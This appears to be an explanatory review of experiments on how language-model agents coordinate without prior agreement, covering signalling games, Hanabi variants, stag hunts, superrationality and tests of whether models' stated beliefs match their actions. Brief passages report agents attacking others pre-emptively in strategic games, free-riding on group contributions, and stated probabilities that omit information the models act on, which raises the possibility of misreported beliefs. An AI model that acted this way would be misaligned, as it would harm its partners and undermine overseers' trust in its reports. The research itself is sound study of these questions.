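Two language models trying to name the same flower usually both say "rose", so they can match without having agreed on anything. Signals are harder to coordinate on. If one agent can switch on a light for another, nothing about the light suggests what it should mean. Hayler and colleagues tested models on nine small games, and a few others, that isolate such difficulties. In most of them, agents can gain by following a convention but cannot agree on one before they play.

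### Text agents and code agents

At each turn, a text agent receives a written description of the game, its role and what it has seen so far, and replies with its next action. A code agent receives only the game description and writes a Python program containing a complete policy for both roles. Hayler and colleagues test code agents with strangers by pairing one program's policy for one role with another program's policy for the other role.

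A finished program can play any number of games without another call to the model, and anyone can read its code. A text agent never writes out its whole policy, so the researchers put it in the same position 100 times and counted how often it made each choice.

Both kinds of agent were told that they would play with independently produced partners and should aim for a high score with them, so a model that relied on a private code disregarded those instructions.

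### When a signal is worth the risk

The Cat and Dog game comes from Hu and colleagues, who used it to test off-belief learning. Alice can use a light to signal to Bob which animal is hidden behind a wall, at no loss of points. She can also remove the wall and lose 5 points, or stop and gain 1. Bob then either guesses the animal, which gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or stops and gains 0.5.

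Let q be the probability that Bob reads the light the way Alice means it. If he is sure to guess, signalling is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

Removing the wall is worth 5 if Bob names the animal he can see. Signalling is at least as good when 20q − 10 ≥ 5, so q must be at least 0.75. A two-player threshold game with a prize of 15 and a safe payment of 11.25 requires the same confidence.

Bob needs much less confidence than Alice. Once she has signalled, guessing is better for him than stopping if 20q − 10 is more than 0.5, where q is his chance of guessing correctly, so 52.5 per cent is enough. Alice also has to allow for the chance that Bob stops, and if he does so one time in five, she needs to be about 81 per cent confident that he will read the light correctly when he does guess.

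With two equally good codes and no reason to favour either, q is 0.5, so Alice should remove the wall, as off-belief learning trains her to do. A habit could change this only if it were very common. If Alice knows which code is more popular, 75 per cent of Bobs must use it for signalling to break even. If she instead follows her own habit, and a share x of all agents prefer the same code, two random agents agree with probability x² + (1 − x)², which reaches 0.75 only when x is about 85 per cent.

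### What the text agents did

When different models played together, they averaged well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat. This worked with its own copies but not with other models.

Gemini's reasoning went wrong in its failed game with GPT-5.2, mentioned in the first section. As Alice, Gemini wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer one code and that removing the wall guaranteed 5, but it signalled anyway to try for 10. Its own reasoning implied that q was about a half, so it gave up a certain 5 for a gamble with an expected payoff of zero. GPT-5.2, as Bob, treated the light as a warning and never considered stopping.

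Several models had no code. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so their signal carried no information. As Bob, Qwen3-Max still guessed "cat" when the light was on and "dog" when it was off. Over 100 games with its own copies, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and scored 0 or less in 53 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three quarters of the time and averaged 4.50 with its copies.

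Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played best. They removed the wall as Alice and stopped when they received a signal as Bob. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did much worse, although it has about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and Qwen3-14B has 14 billion. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models on a different task, in which teams of ten copies of one model could help each other without losing anything themselves. Team performance there was also uncorrelated with general capability.

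Hayler and colleagues found that smaller models did worse in a cut-down version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. That game also requires players to keep track of cards and plan ahead. Caution alone is enough in Cat and Dog, so doing well at it doesn't show that small models understand coordination better.

### The same game in other words

If the small models had inferred that no convention existed, rewording the game should not change their choices. Hayler and colleagues tested this by replacing "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, and separately by translating the description into German. Neither change altered the payoffs or the 75 per cent threshold.

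In the version with coloured lights, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B removed it less often. Qwen3-14B instead stopped the game for 1 more often, and did so even more in German. Grok, Ministral and GPT-5 mini played badly in every version. The small models' good play therefore depended partly on the wording.

A third variant kept the same description but added to the instructions that the partner was an identical copy of the model. This should help, because a model with a settled idea of what the light means can expect its copy to share it. In that case, q is close to 1 and signalling is worth nearly 10.

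The models acted as if they had such an idea, but they did not. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time, down from 75 per cent, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. When they saw a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B removed the wall about half the time, down from more than 95 per cent. As Bob, they guessed more often and stopped less.

Knowing that the partner is a copy seems to be less of a problem in simpler games. Every model in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* had this information, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of seven kinds of two-player game. The study had no comparison group without the information, so it can't show whether the information helped. Ballestero and colleagues found that the information changed agreement on open questions by no more than about two points.

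One likely reason for the difference is that two copies in a matching game face the same question and succeed by giving the same answer. In Cat and Dog, Alice has to turn an animal into a signal and Bob has to turn the signal back into an animal. A shared preference for turning on the light doesn't help unless the model, as Alice, leaves it off for one of the animals and, as Bob, interprets the signal the same way.

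### Does more reasoning help?

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they write before they answer. In two older models, average scores fell between low and high effort, from 3.23 to 0.86 for GPT-5 mini and from 1.20 to 0.41 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok's scores have standard errors of about 1, so its decline may be due to chance. According to Hayler and colleagues, the extra reasoning made both models more likely to imagine a convention and assume that their partner would follow it.

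Newer models removed the wall more often as effort rose, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

At high effort, Claude Opus 5 did about as well as GPT-5.2 had. GPT-5.6 Sol, although more capable overall than GPT-5.2, signalled in about nine out of ten cases at every setting. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B chose much worse without reasoning, so removing it altogether is not a solution. Models need some reasoning to notice the safe option, but with more reasoning they can also find a justification for ignoring it.

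### Programs that work only with themselves

For code agents, Hayler and colleagues collected six programs from each of five models: GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They compared three kinds of pairing. One program can play both roles, two programs by the same model can play together, or two programs by different models can. These are the average scores in four of the games, next to the score that a pair can guarantee without a convention:

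| Game | One program in both roles | Two programs, same model | Two programs, different models | Safe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Ten rounds of signalling | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric version | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi, original version | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 8 |

In Cat and Dog, programs from different models scored close to 0, the average for two codes that agree half the time. Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored a perfect 10 with one another and −1.63 with programs by other models. Claude Opus 4.5's programs conflicted even with one another, averaging −7.50 over only three pairs.

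Many programs based their codes on an ordering. Some placed "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant a cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so an unlit bulb meant a cat. Translation would add more confusion, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

The ten-round game repeats the problem with a square and a circle as signals for a blue and a red lever. Players can learn from earlier rounds and build a code over time. Grok 4.1 Fast paired the signals with the colors in the order the instructions listed them, so the square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro paired them in alphabetical order, so the circle meant blue. DeepSeek V3.2 revealed the first lever, then used the square for "same as last time" and the circle for "changed". Each plan is sensible, but they are incompatible, and programs from different models earned about half of what they could have earned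 by revealing the lever every round.

Some games require players to take different roles. In Brittle Bridge, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both are on it for more than one turn in a row, with a penalty of 1,000. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote a program in which player 0 always goes first. GPT-5.2 wrote one in which both players hold back at random until only one has stepped on. When paired with programs from other models, GPT-5.2's programs averaged −24, while the other four models' averages ranged from −121 to −270.

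### When labels help and when they compete

The two versions of Tiny Hanabi show that the same habit can help or hurt. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C. The second player, who also holds a card, sees that move and replies. If both play B, they earn 8 whatever cards they hold. If the first player uses a move to signal which card they hold, the pair can earn 10, but they can earn 0 if the second player misreads the signal. Two players who understand each other 80 per cent of the time therefore average 8, the same as two who both play B.

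In the symmetric version, two codes are equally good, and a player who ignores labels should play safe. Nearly all the programs shared a convention that nobody had arranged, using A for card 1 and C for card 2. Even programs from different models averaged 9.53.

In the original version, the only code that always earns 10 is C for card 1 and A for card 2, which runs against alphabetical order. Some programs found it from the payoffs, while others followed the order of the labels. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote a program that played A for card 1 and B for card 2. The model calculated that this code would average 9 and described it as natural. Programs from different models averaged 6.48, less than the safe 8, even though this version has a unique best code.

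Hayler and colleagues built another game to isolate this conflict, in which two players must choose the same lever. One lever pays the most, 1.01, and a different one has the label "big red arrow". Either cue would work if both players used it, and the extra 0.01 hardly matters compared with what they would lose by failing to match. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably followed the payoffs across all games of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its programs. People had similar trouble when Crawford and colleagues set a label against a difference of a few cents, though in that experiment the players' interests also conflicted slightly.

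Text agents can use meaning to coordinate well when a task has an intuitive reading. In the Hint-Guess game, one player shows a card from their own hand to tell the other which card in the other's hand is the target. Depending on the hands, the hint may be an identical card, a similar card or one that works only by ruling out the alternatives. Four models gave the hint a person would give in every case of these three types and in 94 per cent of cases that combined similarity with ruling out. The failures came from overly elaborate reasoning. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a card identical to the target, but Grok 4.1 Fast sorted both hands, matched the cards by position and guessed a different card.

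Mixing models does not always reduce their scores. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested full Hanabi with teams of one Grok 3 Mini agent and one to four o4-mini agents. These mixed teams scored between the 14.9 that Grok 3 Mini averaged with copies of itself and the 11.3 that o4-mini averaged with copies of itself. Hayler and colleagues point out that, unlike earlier studies of strangers in Hanabi, this one did not give a score of 0 to games in which the players used up their lives. A misread hint therefore lowered the score less. In Hayler and colleagues' own small version of the game, which has a single life, Gemini 3 Pro hinted two cards at once, one useful and one a duplicate. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would hint only useful cards, so it played the duplicate and ended the game with a score of 0.

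### Writing the principle down

Hayler and colleagues propose giving all agents the same short text of general advice on how to coordinate, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. It doesn't mention any particular game. In their handwritten version, they tell the agent to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention, and they offer two tests: whether a different, equivalent code could replace this one, and whether the players, if symmetric, could swap roles. In Cat and Dog, "on means cat" fails the first test because "on means dog" would work just as well, while removing the wall passes.

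They also had GPT-5.4 search for a better text. It started from five one-sentence principles and added, removed or reworded one principle in each of 20 rounds. To score a text, Grok 4.1 Fast first wrote programs for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge without seeing the text. A separate critic then revised each program to comply with the text, and the revised programs played one another. A new text first had to beat the one it came from in one of the two games. The search then kept it only if no other kept text did at least as well in both games and better in one.

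The result was a single sentence about a third as long as the handwritten version. It recommends actions that remain reasonable if the partner reads them in any of several plausible ways, and warns against those that are "good only if a partner infers one specific unstated rationale".

In Cat and Dog, the handwritten definition worked extremely well for text agents. Hayler and colleagues compared it with giving models worked examples of good play from three other games. The table shows each model's average score as Alice, over five games with each of the four models as Bob, including its own copy:

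| Alice | No help | Worked examples | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.00 | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 5.00 |

With the definition, every pair earned 5 in every game. With worked examples, DeepSeek's average was almost as high, but some of its games still ended in a loss of 10.

The benefits were less consistent elsewhere. These are average scores for text agents playing with their own copies:

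| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, without | Grok 4.1 Fast, with | GPT-5.2, without | GPT-5.2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ten rounds of signalling | 95.8 | 50.0 | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| Tiny Hanabi, original version | 7.38 | 8.22 | 8.92 | 7.64 |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 | −15.9 | −13.0 | −13.7 |

Hayler and colleagues emphasise failure rates, which fell in six of the nine games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2's average score also fell in six games, though sometimes only slightly. In the ten-round game, agents with the definition revealed the lever every round and never built a code, even though a signal is no longer a blind guess once it has worked in earlier rounds. In Brittle Bridge, the definition stopped Grok's agents from destroying the bridge, but 30 per cent of their games took at least 20 turns, often because each agent was waiting for the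 other to go first.

For code agents from different models, the definition raised the average score in Cat and Dog from −0.51 to 4.46. It also led them to choose the lever with a reward of 1.01 over the one with the arrow. But in the symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi, it lowered the average score from 9.53 to 7.10. The programs had shared a convention, which the definition discouraged them from using because it was arbitrary.

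The sentence found by the search did better than the handwritten text when Grok 4.1 Fast played as a text agent. It also brought modest gains when programs written by different models played together. Neither text improved scores in the small Hanabi game.

### Would separate developers adopt the same text?

Hayler and colleagues assume that developers can agree on one definition. According to Treutlein and colleagues, earlier work similarly assumed that developers could agree on a learning algorithm. In Hayler and colleagues' experiments, every agent in a game had the same text. They did not test pairs in which the agents had different definitions or only one had a definition.

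Agreement matters more in some games than in others. In Cat and Dog, an Alice who removes the wall earns 5 with any Bob who names the animal he sees, whatever his instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice without being given any definition. A developer could therefore benefit from adopting the text even if no other developer did. In Brittle Bridge, one player has to go first, so two players instructed to avoid arbitrary roles will both wait unless they are also instructed to randomise.

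Developers may also have a reason not to adopt the definition, because it reduced the average Cat and Dog score from 9.75 to 5.50 when one program played both roles. Given this loss and the gain among different models, a developer benefits only if at least 46 per cent of its program's games are with other developers' programs and those developers adopt the definition too. A company that mostly runs teams of its own agents would do worse with the definition.

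One compromise is to apply the definition only with strangers. An agent would then need to identify strangers and use a reliable code with its other partners. GPT-5.2 had no such code in Cat and Dog when told that its partner was a copy of itself.

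## Do language models take risks that pay only if others take them too?

In Cat and Dog, Alice could remove the wall and no longer depend on how Bob would read her signal, but a player in a stag hunt can avoid depending on the other player only by settling for the safe payoff. Several research groups have run stag hunts with language models, but most let the models see what others had done or told them something about their partners. Few of the results therefore show what a model does when it has no information about the other player.

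### How much confidence the games require

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Two of the games were stag hunts, with these payoffs for a player:

| | Standard: other hunts stag | Standard: other hunts hare | Risky: other hunts stag | Risky: other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
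| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Here the cautious option pays more if the other player takes the risk, so the cutoff formula from the first section needs a small change. If p is the probability that the other player hunts stag, then in the standard version stag is worth 4p on average and hare is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Stag is at least as good as hare when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so a player needs to be at least two-thirds confident that the other will hunt stag. In the risky version the condition is 5p ≥ 3 + p, which requires at least 75 per cent confidence. Two-player threshold games with a prize of 15 require the same two levels of confidence when the safe payment is 10 and 11.25 respectively.

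Those figures apply to a single round, but the models played ten rounds and saw the full history, which makes the risk easier to take. Suppose both players are hunting hare in the standard version, and the first tries stag for two rounds to see whether the second will follow. If the second never does, the first loses 4 in all. If the second switches in the second round and stays with stag, the first loses 2 in the first round and gains 2 in each of the remaining nine, for a net gain of 16. A 20 per cent chance of being followed is enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

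Affonso reports a single coordination rate for each model, but not how often it hunted stag. The rate is the share of rounds in which both players made the same choice, pooled over the two stag hunts and four other games. These rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 and hardly depended on the developer. They are a poor measure of risk-taking, because two players who always hunt hare match every time, and players match in 68 per cent of rounds whether each hunts stag 80 per cent of the time or 20 per cent. The pooled rate also includes matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by failing to match.

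The strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were among nine that played only against simple programs, such as one that always chooses the same option. The other sixteen, mostly cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all played one another and copies of themselves.

### Doubt or temptation

Affonso found much larger differences in ten "cooperation games", most of them prisoner's dilemmas or games about contributing to something everyone shares. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. They fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. A developer's next model may therefore cooperate much more or much less than its last one.

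Some of the gap between models arose because their partners cooperated at different rates. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner defected. Its partners, all simple programs, had cooperated in about 72 per cent of the preceding rounds, compared with 50 per cent for the partners of Claude Haiku 4.5.

These figures also don't show how often models would hunt stag. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff even if the other cooperates, so a model that defects may doubt that its partner will cooperate or may just prefer the higher payoff. In a stag hunt, a self-interested player would decline to hunt stag only if it doubted that the other player would hunt too.

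The same ambiguity appears in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), in which agents running on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini chose in each period whether to attack. Two-agent games ended in an attack 65 per cent of the time, almost always in the first period, before either agent had any evidence about the other. Adding a third agent raised the figure to 81.3 per cent, and letting two agents exchange messages lowered it to 42.5 per cent. Many agents explained an attack as a precaution, but attacking an agent that did nothing was also the best outcome on the list they had been given, so their choices don't show whether they acted out of fear or ambition.

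The temptation to hold back can also affect which models people deploy. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) puts different models in groups that must contribute enough to reach a target. Qwen3-235B contributed the least relative to the others in its group and so came out ahead of them. When a simulation favoured models that did better than others in their group, Qwen3-235B gained the most weight, and groups reached the target less often than when models were chosen at random. In the threshold game, by contrast, players who stay out do better than players who join only if the effort fails.

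### Groups that are willing to join

The first section described models from four families that never succeeded in a stag hunt without messages. The same study, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, also tested agents from a single family, which chose stag 52.2 per cent of the time without messages. A shared family seems to help, but a partner who hunts stag 52 per cent of the time is not worth the risk in either of Affonso's games. When the single-family agents could send messages, they mostly just wrote "stag". They then chose stag 100 per cent of the time, and their average payoff rose from 17.9 to 30.

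Other groups of agents have taken the risk without encouragement. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) reports that the researchers had to require all ten agents in a stag hunt to join, because their model coordinated trivially at any lower threshold. Under the uniform belief about how many others will join, success is also least likely when all ten must join.

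In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in repeated stag hunts, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. In the main setting, five agents run on the same model. An agent that hunts stag gets 4 if at least three agents do so and 0 otherwise, while an agent that hunts hare always gets 2. This is a threshold game with N = 5, K = 3, R = 4 and X = 2, so an agent needs 50 per cent confidence that at least two of the other four will hunt stag to justify hunting stag itself.

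The uniform-belief cutoff is 4 × 3/5, or 2.4, which exceeds the safe payment of 2, so the rule favours stag. An agent that expected each of the others to choose by coin toss would also hunt stag, because the chance of success would be 69 per cent. Stag is worth choosing if each of the others independently hunts it with a probability of at least about 39 per cent. Success here is therefore weak evidence that a model will accept a serious risk. The rule would favour hare if the group needed four agents, which would lower the cutoff to 1.6, or all five, which would lower it to 0.8.

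The experiment is also not a direct test of a global game. The agents knew the payoffs exactly and reported their choices in turn, so the last agent could have read three reports of stag and known that the hunt would succeed. Their instructions were also to help the group coordinate on the "best equilibrium", which largely told them which one to choose.

### When some of the reports are false

Liu and colleagues wanted to know how well groups cope with unreliable communication. They secretly picked some of the agents in each group and reversed every choice those agents made. If such an agent chose stag, the others saw "hare" along with a newly written justification for it, and the game counted the choice as hare. The researchers kept the original choices and calculated success both ways:

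| Agents whose choices were reversed | Success on original choices | Success as executed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the drop in the second column is due to arithmetic rather than a collapse of trust. If all five agents choose stag, the hunt still succeeds after one or two choices are reversed, because at least three stag hunters remain. Reversing three choices leaves only two, so the hunt fails even though every agent chose correctly. With four reversals, the hunt can succeed only if at least two agents originally chose hare.

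The fall from 97 to 78 per cent better reflects how the agents' own choices changed. It does not isolate the harm done by false reports, because the five-agent groups had no matching runs in which every report was true. There were also no runs in which the reports were falsified but the real choices were carried out.

The agents whose choices were left alone might have done better if they had persisted less. They averaged 1.70 when three of the five agents were corrupted and 1.44 when four were, whereas hunting hare every time would have earned them 2. If the game had carried out everyone's original choices, they would have averaged 3.22 and 3.03. No one had told them that any reports were false, but they could see the hunts failing.

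The agents did respond to the reports they saw. An agent that had seen only reports of stag was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than one that had seen only reports of hare. Across the different group sizes and thresholds, one rule predicted 83 per cent of choices: hunt stag if the share of stag reports so far is high enough to make it worthwhile. Giving some weight to earlier rounds raised this to 85 per cent. The best version of the rule matched 96 per cent of GPT-5.2's choices, but no version matched more than 62 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's. These are correlations among agents that shared a history, so they don't show that the models calculate anything like the rule.

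Liu and colleagues also did a small set of runs that mixed GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 8B within a group. Success rates rose in some rounds and fell in others, by up to nine points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With so few runs, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

An agent whose partner runs on the same model can treat its own inclination as a clue to the partner's choice, which a player facing a stranger cannot do. In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason identically should expect to reach the same conclusion, so each needs to compare only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike. He called this superrationality. In the two-player threshold game with R = 15 and X = 9, both joining yields 15 and both playing safe yields 9,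 so superrational players join.

Most partners are not identical. Suppose the other player mirrors Ann's choice with probability r and otherwise joins with probability p. If Ann joins, her probability of success is

r + (1 − r)p.

With r = 0.5 and p = 0.3, this is 0.65. Joining is then worth 9.75 on average, more than the safe 9, although a 30 per cent chance alone would have been far too low to justify joining. When p is 0.3, she needs r to be at least 0.43.

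A causal decision theorist objects to this calculation. She thinks Ann should judge an action by what it would cause, and Ann's joining can't cause the other player to join, because they choose at the same moment and without contact. Mirroring makes Ann's choice a sign of the other player's choice, just as a falling barometer is a sign of a storm but doesn't cause it. On this view, Ann should use her overall probability that the other player will join, which is the same whichever option she takes.

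In a stag hunt, this objection doesn't settle what Ann should do, because her overall probability that the other player will join depends on how likely she thinks she is to join herself. If she puts her own chance of joining at a, the other player joins with probability ra + (1 − r)p, which in this example is 0.5a + 0.15. This is 0.15 if she is sure she won't join and 0.40 if she is undecided (a = 0.5), and in both cases she should play safe. If she is sure she will join, it is 0.65, and joining is right even by causal standards. Joining makes sense only if she is at least 90 per cent sure that she will join.

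Superrationality thus picks out one of two choices that a causal reasoner could also defend. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two views conflict outright.

Program equilibrium, a related idea from computer science, avoids the objection by letting the players submit programs that can read each other's code. One such program joins if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise plays safe. Two copies of it earn 15 each, and against any other program it earns 9. The other player's action then depends on what Ann submits, so a causal reasoner would not object. But developers who work separately will not write identical text, and even an extra space would stop two such programs from cooperating.

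### What copies do when they know they are copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Deborah Sinishaw and colleagues tested whether models can use this kind of similarity. Each of the 13 models played one round without messages and was told that its partners ran on the same model. In the two-player games, each was also instructed to maximise its own reward.

Their scoring needs some care. A score of 1 means the best possible joint payoff, −1 means the worst, and 0 is the payoff in the *worst* symmetric equilibrium. In the threshold game above, that equilibrium is both playing safe, for a total of 18. Both joining gives 30, and one player joining alone gives 9. If two copies each join with a probability of 0.8, their total averages 22.8, and the score is

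(22.8 − 18)/(30 − 18) = 0.40.

The copies' positive score on this measure means only that they did better than the Nash equilibrium in which both players are cautious. The stag hunt has another Nash equilibrium, in which both join, and its score is 1.

Scores were high in games that reward matching choices. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two models that Sinishaw and colleagues reached through their developers' servers, scored above zero in nearly every kind of two-player game. Two small models that anyone can download, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in stag hunts and in games about shared goods. To score in that range in the threshold game above, each copy would have to join 91 to 97 per cent of the time.

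The prisoner's dilemma is a more revealing test of superrationality, because a causal reasoner would defect even against a copy and score 0. Most of the smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged between 0.47 and 0.60. But a model could score 0.5 without drawing any conclusion from being a copy. In a common version of the game, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two copies that each cooperate 38 per cent of the time in this version would score 0.5. People cooperate with strangers about 37 per cent of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas, according to a review of experiments that Affonso cites.

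In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel separated the two explanations more directly. They analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and compared how the models treated copies of themselves with how they treated strangers whose choices were correlated with their own. The models cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy. In the formula's terms, they responded to r, not to who the partner was. Superrationality would predict this result, and it means the effect could extend to models from different developers. Outside an experiment, though, an agent would have to estimate r for itself.

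Similarity hurt the players when they had to take different roles. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 in games that reward different choices, so their copies kept choosing the same thing. If each of two copies picks the first of two options with probability x, they differ with probability 2x(1 − x), which is at most a half, so without something to tell them apart they can do no better than toss a coin. Some models can use the knowledge that their partner is a copy, as in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment.

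Larger groups were harder too. Sinishaw and colleagues put the downloadable models in two teams of two or three agents. In one team game, which resembles the threshold game, both teams earn a reward only if each has enough members choosing the right action. With two actions to choose from, all 11 models scored above zero, from 0.06 to 0.59. With three actions, the scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.24. Even so, the models did best in this game. The researchers left Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna out of the team games because of the cost of running them, so those two models' success in pairs may not extend to groups.

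### Private signals

To test the global-game prediction properly, an experimenter would give each agent its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the safe payment and tell all of them how the errors arise. The agents would choose simultaneously, and the experimenter would record the estimate at which each one stops joining. In Liu and colleagues' game, the predicted point is near 2.4 if three of the five agents must join and near 0.8 if all five must.

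No published experiment seems to clearly test whether language models take risks that pay only if others take them too. *Ex Machina*, a study of AI investors and financial stability, sets out the relevant prediction that investors with private signals withdraw their money when the signal falls below a cutoff. Confirming this for language models would require evidence that their choices follow such a cutoff and that the cutoff changes with the payoffs as the theory requires.

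*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) compares language models with the theory more loosely. It simulates the bank runs of March 2023, with language models as depositors who learn about one another gradually through a social network. In the simulation, 40 per cent of deposits left First Republic, which failed, and 6 per cent left a stronger regional bank, which survived. The study's global-game benchmark puts withdrawals from Silicon Valley Bank above 99 per cent, and the simulated run was more gradual. But the theory assumes that depositors all choose at the same time, and these did not. The models may also have known how the real runs ended, because their training data probably included the heavy newspaper coverage.

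## Can a language model's belief about other agents be measured?

A language model may choose the safe option in a stag hunt because it assigns a low probability to its partner joining the hunt, or because it is risk-averse. To tell which, an experimenter needs to know that probability.

The belief a model states about its partner can differ both from the belief its choices imply and from how often such partners join. Suppose a model plays the two-player threshold game with a prize of 15 and a partner from another developer. When asked, the model gives the partner a 70 per cent chance of joining. But it joins only when the safe payment is 6 or less, which implies a probability of 40 per cent if it cares only about average payoffs. At a safe payment of 6, such partners join 53 per cent of the time. The stated 70 per cent is therefore too high, and it doesn't explain the model's choices unless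 the model also dislikes risk.

Experiments on coordination rarely collect all three. In Liu and colleagues' stag hunts, each agent gave a confidence score and a short justification along with its choice. But Liu and colleagues did not infer the first speaker's beliefs from its choices, although it had seen no reports from the other agents in that round. The best tests of whether stated beliefs explain actions come from decisions about facts.

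### Checking stated beliefs against actions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, give a model the same information in two separate conversations, asking it to state a probability in the first and choose an action in the second. The model has no memory of the first conversation during the second, so stating a probability can't influence its action, whereas it might influence a person's. The experimenters know the true outcome, but the model does not.

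Experimenters who study people usually assume that their participants want more money. Yamin and colleagues think it hard to justify any such assumption about a language model, so they allow it to have any preferences over actions and outcomes. They also allow some randomness. If θ is the unknown outcome, the agent picks the probability q_a of each action a to maximise

Σ_a q_a·E[u(a, θ)] − C(q).

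The average E uses the agent's own belief about θ, and u can be any utility function that makes the belief matter. C is a penalty that can keep the agent from always taking its best action. One choice of C makes the agent err more often when the options are close in value, and another makes it reluctant to depart from a habit.

Any agent of this kind passes two tests if it states its true belief. The first is that its action gives no information about the outcome beyond the stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If 18 of those 40 are ill, and 12 of the other 60, the model's probabilities are calibrated, since 30 of the 100 are ill. But 45 per cent of the patients it diagnosed are ill, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, so the model fails the test because its diagnoses reflect information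 about the patients that its stated probabilities left out. A model that states its true belief can pass even if that belief is wrong.

A model that states random numbers and acts at random can also pass the first test, so a second test checks whether actions shift systematically with the stated belief. With two actions, the model should become more likely to diagnose the disease as its stated probability rises. The experiment had a third action, declining to diagnose, so Yamin and colleagues give each action a score from 0 to 1 for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. They sort the stated probabilities into five groups and choose the scores that maximize the smallest increase, from one group to the next, in the average score of the actions taken. That increase, γ, is positive if the actions move consistently with the belief and negative if no choice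 of scores makes the average rise from each group to the next.

Data that pass both tests could have come from an agent that held the stated belief, but also from a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues prove that nobody can learn more than this from a model's outputs without assuming something about its preferences.

### Four medical tasks

The four tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease from heart tracings and patient details, diabetes from health records, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The heart disease and diabetes tasks used real data, and the fever and crying tasks used statistical models built by a specialist. Each task had 200 cases, and each language model answered each case five times.

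All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To see by how much, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict illness from the stated probability, then trained it again with the model's action as an extra clue. This table gives the average reduction in the program's squared error, along with the average γ:

| Model | Reduction in error from knowing the action | γ |
|---|---|---|
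| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

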